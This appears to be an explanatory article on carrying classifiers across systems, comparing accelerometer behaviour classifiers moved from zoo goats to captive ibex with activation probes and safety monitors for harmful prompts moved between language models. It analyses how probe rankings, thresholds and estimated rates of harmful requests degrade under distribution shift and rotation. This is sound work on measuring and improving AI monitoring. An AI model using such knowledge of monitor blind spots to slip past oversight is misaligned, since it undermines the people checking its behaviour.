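# Transferring behaviour classifiers and capability tests from proxies to target systems: when calibration carries over

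## Why classifiers are fitted on stand-ins, and what it means for them to carry over

A behaviour classifier is a rule that assigns a label, such as "walking" or "refusing", to a stretch of sensor data, text or a language model's internal activity. Fitting one requires correctly labelled examples. Researchers can't collect these for some animals and AI systems, so they fit the classifier on a stand-in, the *proxy* or *surrogate*, and apply it to the system they care about, the *target*. Biologists use captive or domestic animals in place of wild ones. AI researchers use open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, in place of closed models that outsiders can only query. Some also use weaker or more accessible models to develop tests of what AI systems can do, and then draw conclusions about a stronger model.

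### A wild goat and a closed model

The Alpine ibex, a wild goat that lives high in the central European Alps, copes badly with heat, so conservation biologists want to know how it spends its day. A collar with an accelerometer, a sensor that records acceleration many times a second, can log the animal's movements, but somebody has to label which movements are walking and which are eating. The terrain rules out watching wild ibex to do this, and there are few in captivity. Dickinson, Twining and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of using surrogates for behaviour classification of accelerometer data*, therefore used pygmy goats as stand-ins. They put collars on nine goats at Belfast Zoo, filmed them for 654 minutes, labelled the recordings by hand and fitted a classifier. They then tested it on six captive ibex in a Swedish wildlife park, where they could check its labels by watching the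 animals. The classifier labelled roughly 55% of the ibex data correctly.

Stand-ins are common in this field. Jeantet, Oosthuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards automated behaviour monitoring in wildlife*, reviewed 125 studies and found that 49% of those using labelled examples took the labels from captive animals. Five studies tried a different species. *Using accelerometers to develop time-energy budgets of wild fur seals* pooled data from twelve captive fur seals and sea lions of four species, on the grounds that build varies little within the family. Wang, Nickel and colleagues (2015), in *Movement, resting, and attack behaviors of wild pumas*, trained a classifier on two captive pumas for use on wild ones in the Santa Cruz Mountains of California, where six of the twelve collared animals gave usable data. They could check the results only in part. The share of time classified as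 movement rose with the distance between GPS fixes, but GPS fixes can't distinguish eating from grooming.

The alternatives to stand-ins take more work or are less informative. Thirteen of the 125 studies mounted cameras on the animals, which researchers then have to retrieve. Other researchers skip labels and let an algorithm sort the recordings into clusters, then guess which behaviour each cluster represents. Jeantet and colleagues describe a test of this on captive condors whose behaviour was on record. One clustering method reached 61% accuracy, compared with 91% for a classifier trained with labels. After correction for chance, the clustering method's agreement with the true labels was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for the labelled classifier.

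With a closed language model the obstacle is access. A model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and many tools for detecting deception or misuse read those numbers. Customers of a closed model see only what comes through its programming interface. That is text and, at best, the log-probabilities of a handful of likely next tokens, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out; the Claude and GPT-5 families give out no log-probabilities at all. Where a provider does release them, an outsider can learn one thing about the inside of the model. For a yes-or-no question,

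log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no),

where z is the activation vector at the last layer and each u is a fixed vector that the model associates with a possible answer. The left side is available and the right side is a projection of z onto a single direction. The outsider gets one number out of thousands, and nothing from the middle layers.

People with access to a model's internals, such as its developer or an appointed auditor, can carry an activation probe (a small classifier that reads activations) from one model to its successor, which spares them collecting activations and refitting the probe for every release. An outsider cannot run a probe on a closed model, but can feed the closed model's text to an open model and read the open model's internals. *Sightline* (2026), which traces how data flow from an application's inputs into a language model's output, works this way. The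 open "reader" uses a readout and threshold fitted on its own outputs, without labels from the closed model. The "closed" models in the experiment were open models treated as closed, so that the experimenters could compare the reader's results with a reading of the real internals.

### How the instruments work

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes. Rudd, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Six decades of animal accelerometry*, divide the signal into a slow "static" part, which comes from gravity and shows how the animal's body is tilted, and a fast "dynamic" part, which comes from its movement. The analyst estimates the static part with a moving average and subtracts it from the raw signal. The three dynamic components then combine into a measure of how vigorously the animal is moving:

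VeDBA = √(Dx² + Dy² + Dz²).

Next the analyst cuts the recording into windows, which last from under a second to five minutes depending on the study, and describes each window by features such as average tilt, variability and the dominant frequency of the stride. Dickinson and colleagues took 40 readings a second, computed 39 features and kept 17. Their classifier was a random forest of 500 decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the features and outputs a behaviour. The window is labelled with the behaviour chosen by the most trees. Adding up the labels gives an *activity budget*, the share of its time that the animal spends on each behaviour, which is usually what the ecologist wants.

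An activation probe is simpler. The version in Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, starts from 450 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, with pairs such as killing a Python process and killing a person, so that alarming words turn up on both sides. The model processes a prompt. The researcher picks one layer, takes the activations there for the prompt's last eight tokens and averages them, which leaves a vector x of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers depending on the model. After putting those numbers on a common scale, the probe computes

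score = w · x + b,

a weighted sum plus a constant, with weights that logistic regression has chosen to separate the two kinds of prompt.

Because the sum is linear, only movement along w changes the score, so a new model's activations can shift a long way at right angles to w without affecting it. If the new model adds the same vector δ to every prompt's activations, every score moves by w · δ. The prompts keep their order, but a different set can lie above a fixed cut-off.

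To act on a score, someone has to choose that cut-off, the *threshold*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chose one for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team picked the threshold that minimised a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms on a validation set (labelled prompts kept out of the fitting), with false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts weighted most heavily. The resulting error rates hold for the validation data, but anyone who uses the threshold on other prompts or another model has to measure them again. The team deliberately tested the probes on different kinds of prompts from those used to choose the threshold.

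A capability test uses a set of tasks to estimate what a system can do. In the simplest version, a tester gives the system, say, 200 tasks, a grader marks each as solved or not, and the share solved is the estimate. If the system solves 120, the estimate is 60%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. This estimate applies to that kind of task, under those conditions, with that grader. Sometimes the tester cannot run the full set on the target because it costs too much or the target does not exist yet. The tester can then use several weaker models as stand-ins, recording each one's score on the full set and on a cheaper measure, fit a curve relating the two, and read off the target's expected score.

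### The basic measures

Take 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a probe with a fixed threshold. The numbers are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 (true positives) | 450 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 8,550 (true negatives) |

The *base rate*, the share of cases that are truly positive, is 10%. *Recall* (also called sensitivity) is the share of positive cases that the probe flags: 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of negative cases that it flags: 450 of 9,000, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct: 800 of 1,250, or 64%.

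Recall depends only on the left column and the false-positive rate only on the right one, so neither changes if only the proportion of harmful to harmless prompts changes, as van Amsterdam (2024) explains in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. Precision depends on both columns, so it does change. If the base rate falls to 1%, the same probe with the same threshold flags 80 harmful prompts and 495 harmless ones, and precision drops to about 14%.

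*Discrimination* is how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones, regardless of threshold. It is usually measured by the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Van Amsterdam defines a model as calibrated at 10% if exactly 10% of the cases to which it assigns that probability turn out positive. A weaker requirement is that the average predicted probability matches the base rate. Calibration in the wider sense also covers thresholds, since a threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on the proxy is expected to give the same rate on the target.

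A model can rank cases well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It has an AUC of 0.91, and doctors often use a threshold of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change. But no patient could score above 1%, so the threshold would select nobody and recall would be zero. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives a simpler example, in which a model gives every negative case a score just under 0.5 and every positive case a score just over it. This model ranks perfectly but is very badly calibrated. Conversely, a model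 that gives every case the base rate as its probability is calibrated but cannot tell any two cases apart.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, depends on both how well a classifier ranks cases and where it draws its boundaries. Much of the animal work reports accuracy, along with precision and recall for each behaviour. A low figure may mean that the classifier ranks badly, or that it ranks well but draws its boundaries in the wrong place. *Recalibration*, which uses some data from the target to reset the scores or the threshold while keeping the ranking, can fix misplaced boundaries but not a bad ranking.

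### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" means different things in different fields. When Dickinson and colleagues write of using surrogates to calibrate collar data, they mean fitting, or matching sensor patterns to observed behaviours. They also use the word for correcting each collar's clock, orientation and sensor offsets before putting it on an animal. Statisticians use it in neither sense, so a classifier calibrated on goats in the first sense can be badly calibrated on ibex in the statistical sense. From here on, calibration has the statistical meaning, except where it is identified as a source's term for fitting.

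### What can survive the move

In the simplest kind of transfer, *frozen transfer*, the researcher applies the classifier to the target without changing its weights or its threshold. "Does it work?" is then too coarse a question. It breaks into three:

1. Does the ranking survive? Do positive cases on the target still tend to score above negative ones?
2. Does the threshold survive? Does the old cut-off still give the old recall and false-positive rate?
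3. Does the estimated rate or capability survive? Is the activity budget, the share of harmful prompts or the predicted test score close to the truth?

Even if a classifier's ranking carries over from proxy to target, its threshold may not. Chlenski and colleagues measure how well one model's answers predict another's by the squared correlation between their log-odds, the quantity in the equation for yes-or-no questions above. That correlation is 1 even if the target's log-odds are always double the proxy's. In that case a cut-off of 2 on the proxy corresponds to 4 on the target, and anyone who keeps it at 2 will flag too much. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a probe that scored vulnerable code above the repaired version of the same code in 61–67% of pairs, on types of security flaw absent from its training data. This helps someone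 who has both versions to compare, but a programmer with a single file needs an absolute threshold, which the paper leaves to future work.

The estimated rate depends on the error rates and on the base rate together. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π, the share of cases that a classifier flags is

q = rπ + f(1 − π).

For the invented probe above, q is 12.5% when the true rate is 10%, which is tolerable, and 5.75% when the true rate is 1%, which is nearly six times the true rate. At a true rate of 20%, the misses and false alarms cancel and q is exactly right, though the probe still mislabels 8% of the cases. An analyst can correct the estimate with π = (q − f)/(r − f), where π is the true rate, but only if the values of r and f hold on the target, which is left unchecked in a frozen transfer.

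The same arithmetic distorts the activity budget in animal work. *Seeing It All*, a study of captive fur seals and sea lions, classified travelling so poorly that its model would probably count around half of a wild seal's travelling time as grooming or foraging. The purpose of a capability test is usually the estimate itself. Suppose a curve fitted on weaker models predicts that a new system will solve 40% of a set of tasks, and it solves 70%. The curve may still have correctly ranked the new system above all the older ones, but a developer who had planned extra safeguards at 50% would have released it without them.

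## The conditions under which calibration carries over, in theory

How well a classifier transfers depends on how the target differs from the proxy. Let x be what the classifier reads (features of collar data, the text of a prompt, a vector of activations) and y the true label, 1 or 0. Let p(x, y) be the distribution on the proxy, meaning how often each reading occurs with each label, and p′(x, y) the distribution on the target. In a frozen transfer, the researcher has labelled examples from the proxy but only unlabelled readings from the target. These data are enough to estimate p′(x), how often each reading occurs on the target, but not p′(y|x), the chance that a given reading there comes from a positive case.

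Collecting more unlabelled readings doesn't help. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) contains a proof that, for an arbitrary classifier, nobody can work out accuracy on the target from p(x, y) and p′(x) without an assumption that settles p′(y|x) uniquely. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy without target labels works for every kind of difference. The researcher has to assume that some part of the distribution stays the same, and there are two natural candidates, because the distribution factors in two ways:

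p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y).

If p(y|x) stays the same and p(x) changes, the difference is a *covariate shift*. If p(x|y) stays the same and p(y) changes, it is a *label shift*. If both p(y|x) and p(x|y) change, the relation between readings and labels has changed, and the difference is a *concept shift*.

### A different mix of readings

Covariate shift means p′(x) ≠ p(x) while p′(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, wild ibex may spend more time on steep ground than zoo goats, so their collars record more windows with a strong tilt. This is a covariate shift if a window with a given tilt and rhythm is equally likely to represent walking in either animal. Similarly, moving a prompt classifier to a new model involves covariate shift if the new model's users write longer and more technical prompts but human labellers would judge any given prompt as they did before.

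In this case, a classifier that gives each reading its true probability on the proxy also does so on the target. Van Amsterdam proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated, and adds that the average calibration of an imperfect one will generally change. For example, a classifier that overestimates the probability of walking on steep ground and underestimates it on flat ground can be right on average for goats but wrong for ibex if the two species spend different shares of their time on steep ground.

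A classifier's ranking may get worse on a target with more ambiguous windows, even when every probability is right. For example, a perfectly calibrated classifier might score half the windows on a proxy 0.1 and nearly all the rest 0.9. Its AUC is then about 0.90, and a threshold of 0.5 gives a false-positive rate of about 10%. If it remains calibrated on a target where nearly all windows score 0.4 or 0.6, in equal numbers, its AUC falls to about 0.60 and the false-positive rate at the same threshold rises to about 40%.

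The researcher can predict such changes by re-weighting the proxy data. Under covariate shift, p′(x, y) = v(x) · p(x, y), where v(x) = p′(x)/p(x) measures how much more common a reading is on the target than on the proxy. Multiplying each error on the proxy's labelled examples by its v(x) and averaging the results therefore gives the average error on the target. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the definition of covariate shift and this method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses the same identity to refit a classifier's probabilities. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled goat windows come from flat ground and 100 from steep ground, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the flat ones and 25% of the steep ones, or 7% overall. If 70% of ibex windows are steep, each steep goat window gets a weight of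 7 and each flat one a weight of 1/3, and the estimated error on ibex is 19%.

Re-weighting depends heavily on the rare windows. With only five steep goat windows, each would get a weight of 140, and a single labelling mistake among them would move the estimate by 14 percentage points. With no steep windows, there would be nothing to re-weight. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) therefore assumes that readings common on the target are not vanishingly rare on the proxy. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and can behave arbitrarily badly. Even in milder cases, the method can be unstable in finite samples, as *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out. One compromise is to raise v(x) to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the extreme weights but corrects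 less of the shift.

### A different base rate

Label shift means p′(y) ≠ p(y) while p′(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, ibex may rest for more of the day than goats, while resting and walking each produce the same collar readings in both species. Similarly, harmful requests may make up half of a test set and 2% of real traffic, but be worded in the same ways in both.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, fitted in August on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. The classifier's output depends on the disease only through the X-ray. If the X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same in both months, and so do those of patients without it, the classifier flags the same share of each group as before, and its recall, false-positive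 rate and AUC all carry over.

Precision and predicted probabilities do not carry over when the base rate changes. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 0.90 and a *specificity*, the share of harmless prompts it leaves unflagged, of 0.95. Among 10,000 test prompts, half of them harmful, it flags 4,500 harmful and 250 harmless ones, so 95% of its flags are right. Among 10,000 prompts, 2% of them harmful, it flags 180 harmful and 490 harmless ones, so about 27% of its flags are right.

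Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction for probabilities in 2002. For two labels, with a base rate of π on the proxy and π′ on the target, it amounts to

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)].

A prompt with a 0.9 probability of being positive has odds of 9 to 1. A fall in the base rate from 50% to 2% multiplies those odds by 2/98, which lowers the probability to about 16%. Every case's odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in the other direction, where positives rise from 50% to 80% of cases. Even the best possible classifier for the proxy then needs correcting, and a case it scored 0.5 should score 0.8.

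The target's base rate is usually unknown, and Saerens and colleagues compare two ways of estimating it from unlabelled target data. The first uses the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to cases of each true class, and solves for the base rate that would produce the observed share of flags. The second starts with the proxy's base rate, uses it to correct the probability for every target case, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested both methods on artificial data generated with label shift, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true rate was 10%, the repeated correction gave an average estimate of 14.7%, and the confusion matrix gave 18.1%. Adjusting the probabilities with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to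 the 94.0% achievable with the true rate.

The confusion matrix probably did worse because Saerens and colleagues estimated it on the training data, where a network tends to make fewer mistakes than on new cases. Lipton and colleagues measure it on a held-out half of the labelled data. Their version works even with biased or badly calibrated classifiers, provided that label shift holds, every class on the target also occurs on the proxy, and the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the last condition means that the classifier must flag positive and negative cases at different rates.

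### Correcting an observed rate

With two classes the confusion-matrix method reduces to a formula from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have the disease, and gave the adjustment. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. With specificity s in place of 1 − f, the earlier equation for the flagged share becomes

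q = rπ′ + (1 − s)(1 − π′) = (r + s − 1)π′ + (1 − s).

Solving for the true rate gives

π′ = (q + s − 1)/(r + s − 1).

If 2% of prompts are harmful, the monitor with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 6.7% of all prompts (1.8% correctly and 4.9% falsely). From that 6.7%, the formula gives the share of harmful prompts as (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2%.

Now suppose the specificity is 0.95 on the proxy but 0.90 on the target. The monitor flags 1.8% + 9.8% = 11.6%, and the analyst, still using 0.95, computes (0.116 − 0.05)/0.85 = 7.8%. This is nearly four times the true rate, and the analyst can't detect the mistake from the unlabelled total. An error in the other direction is easier to notice. If the target's specificity is really 0.97, the monitor flags about 4.7% and the corrected rate is slightly below zero.

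For rare behaviours, the false-positive rate is the main source of error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that its contribution to the relative error is the false-positive rate divided by the base rate, so a 5% false-positive rate at a base rate of 2% adds about 2.5 times the true rate to the uncorrected estimate. Specificity therefore has to be known precisely. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, the specificity for one set of films was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Setting negative estimates to zero introduces bias. In simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the formula then overestimated the true rate when that rate was 5% or less and specificity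 was 95% or less, conditions that the monitor in the example meets.

If the denominator, r + s − 1, is small, the classifier barely distinguishes the two classes, and small errors in q become large errors in π′. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged nothing, although the batch contained failures, so no re-weighting of its flags could recover the true rate.

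All of this assumes that someone has measured r and s on cases like the target's. Medical statisticians disagree about how safe that assumption is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating recall and specificity as stable "for all intents and purposes", while noting that they can vary indirectly with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) warns that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower recall and higher specificity where it is rare. One reason is that disease comes in degrees, as *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* argues for detecting the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in tissue samples. The warning seems the better guide here. A probe fitted on blatant requests for help with a crime may have lower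 recall on cautious ones, and if real users are more cautious than the people who wrote the test set, p(x|y) has changed along with the base rate.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) loosens the assumption by letting the base rate change differently within known subgroups, such as age groups, and requiring only that positive and negative cases within each subgroup look the same as before. An ecologist could use season or sex in the same way. But someone has to record the subgroup, and the correction would still fail if the behaviour itself looked different from before. The same limit applies to automated judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can apply a judge's error rates measured on one model to another only if those rates don't depend on which model wrote the answers.

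### A different relation between readings and labels

Van Amsterdam chooses between covariate shift and label shift by asking what causes what. When the readings cause the label, as a patient's age and cholesterol affect a later heart attack, a change of population naturally alters p(x) and leaves p(y|x) unchanged. When the label causes the readings, as a disease causes symptoms, the change alters p(y) and leaves p(x|y) unchanged. So calibration survives in the first case and discrimination in the second, but typically not both. He checked this against published validations of heart-disease models and found, as predicted, that discrimination varied more for models that forecast an outcome than for diagnostic models. The comparison is lopsided, since only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models.

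An animal's behaviour causes the acceleration its collar records, which suggests label shift. A prompt's harmfulness label is a judgement about its text, which suggests covariate shift. But these arguments apply to a new population measured through the same mechanism, and a change of species or model can change the mechanism. If ibex and goats move differently during the same behaviour, their collars record different readings. A prompt classifier's scores can still mean the same thing after a company replaces the model that answers the prompts, because the text and the judgement stay the same, but this reason doesn't apply to an activation probe, whose readings come from inside the model.

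In a concept shift, both p′(y|x) ≠ p(y|x) and p′(x|y) ≠ p(x|y). The jerk of a lowered head might mean eating in a pygmy goat and walking in an ibex with heavy horns. A pattern of activations that accompanies deception in one model might accompany the writing of fiction in another. Van Amsterdam concludes that in this case data from the proxy guarantee neither discrimination nor calibration. The general remedy is labelled data from the target.

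Some concept shifts are mild and change a probe's error rates without changing how it ranks cases. Suppose a probe's scores on the proxy are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for negative cases and mean 2 for positive cases. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is above zero 92% of the time, and the AUC is 0.92. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 64%. If every score is 0.5 higher on the target, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold flags about 12.6% of negative cases, and recall rises to 80%. Raising the threshold to 2.145 would restore the old error rates, but this requires knowing how much the scores rose.

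An analyst who mistakes such a rise for a label shift will make the base-rate estimate worse by correcting for it. At a true base rate of 10%, the probe flags about 11% of cases on the proxy and 19% on the target. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the target with the error rates measured on the proxy gives an estimate of 24%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 19%.

Lipton and colleagues offer a partial check, which re-weights the proxy's labelled cases to the estimated base rate and compares their readings with the unlabelled readings from the target. Under label shift, the two sets of readings should have the same distribution, up to sampling error. In the example they would differ, detectably so in a large enough sample, because no mixture of curves centred on 0 and 2 matches a mixture of curves centred on 0.5 and 2.5. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch,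 because the unlabelled readings could look exactly the same if the labels were swapped on the target.

Despite this, Lipton and colleagues recommend their correction as one of the first things to try even where the label shift assumption fails, since it may be a good approximation. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) offers theoretical support for the observation that related maximum-likelihood estimates are robust. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the departure from label shift. In the case above, a departure of half a standard deviation more than doubled the estimated base rate.

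### A bound on the target's error

Theory can also limit how badly a classifier does without assuming a particular kind of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h from some family H, such as all linear classifiers. With 95% confidence, its error rate on the target satisfies

ε_target(h) ≤ ε_proxy(h) + ½D + 4√[(2d log(2m) + log 40)/m] + λ.

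- ε_proxy(h) is the classifier's error rate on the proxy, which the researcher can measure with the labels there.
- D measures how far apart the two sets of readings are, as far as classifiers in H can tell. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree with each other on the proxy and on the target. The largest gap over all pairs is ½D. Disagreement between classifiers involves no true labels, so unlabelled readings are enough to estimate it. In practice Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell proxy readings from target readings.
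- The square-root term allows for having only m unlabelled readings from each side. It grows with d, the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family H is.
- λ is the joint error. Let h* be the single classifier in H with the lowest total error on proxy and target together. Then λ = ε_proxy(h*) + ε_target(h*).

λ enters the bound because the proof compares h with h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½D higher on the target than on the proxy, and on the proxy they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of its proxy error, ½D, and the errors of h* on the proxy and the target, which together make up λ.

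One of the two error rates that make up λ is measured on the target, so λ cannot be estimated without target labels. Suppose the proxy and target have identical readings and one classifier labels both perfectly, so that D and λ are both zero. If every target label is then reversed, D and the error on the proxy do not change, but any classifier that labels a reading correctly on one system mislabels it on the other. λ therefore rises to 1, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate on the target. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which case holds. A researcher with enough target labels to estimate λ could use them to measure the classifier's error directly and would not need the bound.

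*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a version of the bound without λ, but it contains the error of one side's labelling rule on the other side, which again involves the target's labels. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that any meaningful bound needs separate terms for the differences in readings and in labelling. This matters in practice because a popular technique shrinks D by training a network to convert readings into features that look alike on proxy and target. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns that this isn't enough to keep the target error low, since λ can remain large.

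The bound is also too loose to forecast the error rate of most probes. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097. Even with a million unlabelled readings each from the proxy and the target, the square-root term is about 1.4, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For a linear classifier with 17 features and 100,000 readings, the term is about 0.27. The bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. It also concerns the overall error rate at a fixed threshold, so it doesn't distinguish a bad ranking from a misplaced cut-off.

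### Why a linear probe can survive a rotation

A classifier can still work when D is large. Further training can move a model's activations so far that a simple classifier tells the old ones from the new almost perfectly. Half of D is then close to 1 and the bound is useless, yet a probe trained before the change may work nearly as well as it did. Only movement along w changes the probe's score, so activations can move any distance parallel to the probe's flat boundary without affecting the score.

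In high dimensions, such movement is likely if activations shift in a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random step typically has a component along any fixed w of only 1/√4096, or about 1.6%, of its length. But further training doesn't move activations at random. Tsatsos reads earlier studies as showing that further training keeps most of a model's representation but can change the parts that safety training targets, which a probe for harmful requests is likely to read.

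A rotation changes the direction in which the classes differ. Let u be the vector from the average negative activation to the average positive one. The gap between the average scores of the two classes is

w · u = |w| |u| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and u. If u starts out parallel to w and further training turns it by θ without changing its length, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the gap. That share is 87% at 30° and still 50% at 60°. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works out the same relation for a probe that learns to tell squares from circles when they are red and then has to do so when they are blue. The probe transfers to the extent that the two directions align. At right angles it can't separate the shapes at all, and beyond 90° it gets them the wrong way round.

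For the earlier normal curves, if the spread of scores along w stays the same, a 30° rotation narrows the gap from 2 to 1.73 and lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89. A 60° rotation lowers it to 0.76. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in updated models and found little change in AUC.

The threshold can also carry over after a moderate rotation if the midpoint between the two classes stays in the same place along w. After the 30° rotation, the cut-off of 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 6.5% instead of 5% and a recall of 59% instead of 64%. Adding 0.5 to every score leaves the AUC unchanged but raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 12.6%. Such an offset doesn't change the angle between the old and new class directions, because u is the difference between two averages, and anything that further training adds to both cancels out.

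## Experiments with surrogate species

Experiments are needed to show how closely two real species meet the theoretical conditions for transfer. Researchers usually fit a classifier on one species, apply it to another without refitting, and compare its labels with video. Dickinson and colleagues, working with pygmy goats and Alpine ibex, also measured how well each classifier worked on new animals of the species it was fitted on, a comparison that many such experiments lack.

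### New animals and new species

The nine goats were all female and spent time in two enclosures, a sloping grass paddock and a flat concrete yard. The ibex, two males and four females, had a much larger enclosure with grass, rocks and small cliffs, where the team filmed them for 516 minutes. The cross-species test covered the nine behaviours that both species showed: standing, resting, eating, walking, trotting, running, grooming, shaking and aggression.

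The team fitted a random forest to each species. Each tree in a forest is trained on a different random sample of the labelled data, so the errors of individual trees partly cancel out when the trees vote. A *random split* put 60% of the labelled data into training and 40% into testing, so every animal contributed to both. An *individual split* put all of each animal's data into either training or testing, so the forest was tested on animals absent from its training data. The team repeated this for every combination of animals.

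Besides accuracy, the paper reports the F1 score for each behaviour, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A behaviour with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average of the two is 0.5. The mean F1 gives every behaviour the same weight, so shaking, which the ibex did for under three minutes in total, counts as much as eating, which they did for more than two hours.

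The values in the paper's text and tables differ slightly, so the table below gives all of them. The middle pair of figures for new ibex comes from a row in the paper's tables that has no species name.

| Test | Accuracy | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Goats, random split | 97.8% | 0.96 |
| Ibex, random split | 98.6% | 0.96 |
| Goats, individual split | 57.8% or 57.9% | 0.34 |
| Ibex, individual split | 56.7%, 63.0% or 65.5% | 0.37, 0.46 or 0.40 |
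| Goats to ibex | 54.3% or 55.5% | 0.47 or 0.48 |
| Shuffled labels | 15.4% | 0.04 |

For the last row, the team randomly assigned behaviours to the data in the proportions observed, then fitted a forest to these labels. The forest trained on goats did far better on ibex than this baseline. A tougher baseline is to always predict "standing", which would be correct for about 28% of the filmed ibex time.

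Accuracy fell by 33 to 42 percentage points when the forest had to label new ibex instead of familiar ones. Changing the species as well lowered accuracy by roughly another 2 to 10 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. At least three-quarters of the total drop, from 98% to 55%, therefore appears as soon as the individual changes, though a reader who sees only those two figures would naturally attribute it to the species. Mean F1 did not fall further when the species changed. The table that reports both tests gives 0.46 for new individuals and 0.48 across species, a negligible difference when F1 varies so much between behaviours. Dickinson and colleagues conclude that differences between individuals are the main limitation.

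The 98% is the misleading figure, because a random split can put readings from the same walk, taken a fraction of a second apart, in both the training and test sets. The forest is then tested on near-copies of its training data. This is a fair test for someone who wants to label more data from the same collared animals, but a poor guide to how the forest will do on any other animal, wild or captive.

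The small extra drop in accuracy from changing species may also be an underestimate. In the individual split, the ibex forest was trained on only about four ibex, while data from as many as nine goats were available for the goat forest. With equal numbers, the ibex forest might have had a larger advantage. Accuracy also depended heavily on the common behaviours. When the team thinned these out, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 47.7% on new ibex and from 57.8% to 42.1% on new goats, though mean F1 rose a little for both. Goats and ibex both spent most of the filmed time standing, resting, eating or walking, so the same forest could score much lower on a species with a different routine.

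### Leg length, sex and terrain

Dickinson and colleagues offer several explanations for the errors on ibex, one of which is leg length. Pygmy goats stand 31 to 45 cm tall, compared with 73 to 84 cm for female ibex and 90 to 101 cm for males. Longer legs change the length and frequency of the stride, which changes the acceleration that a collar records. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment included only one pair of species, so it can't isolate the effect of leg length.

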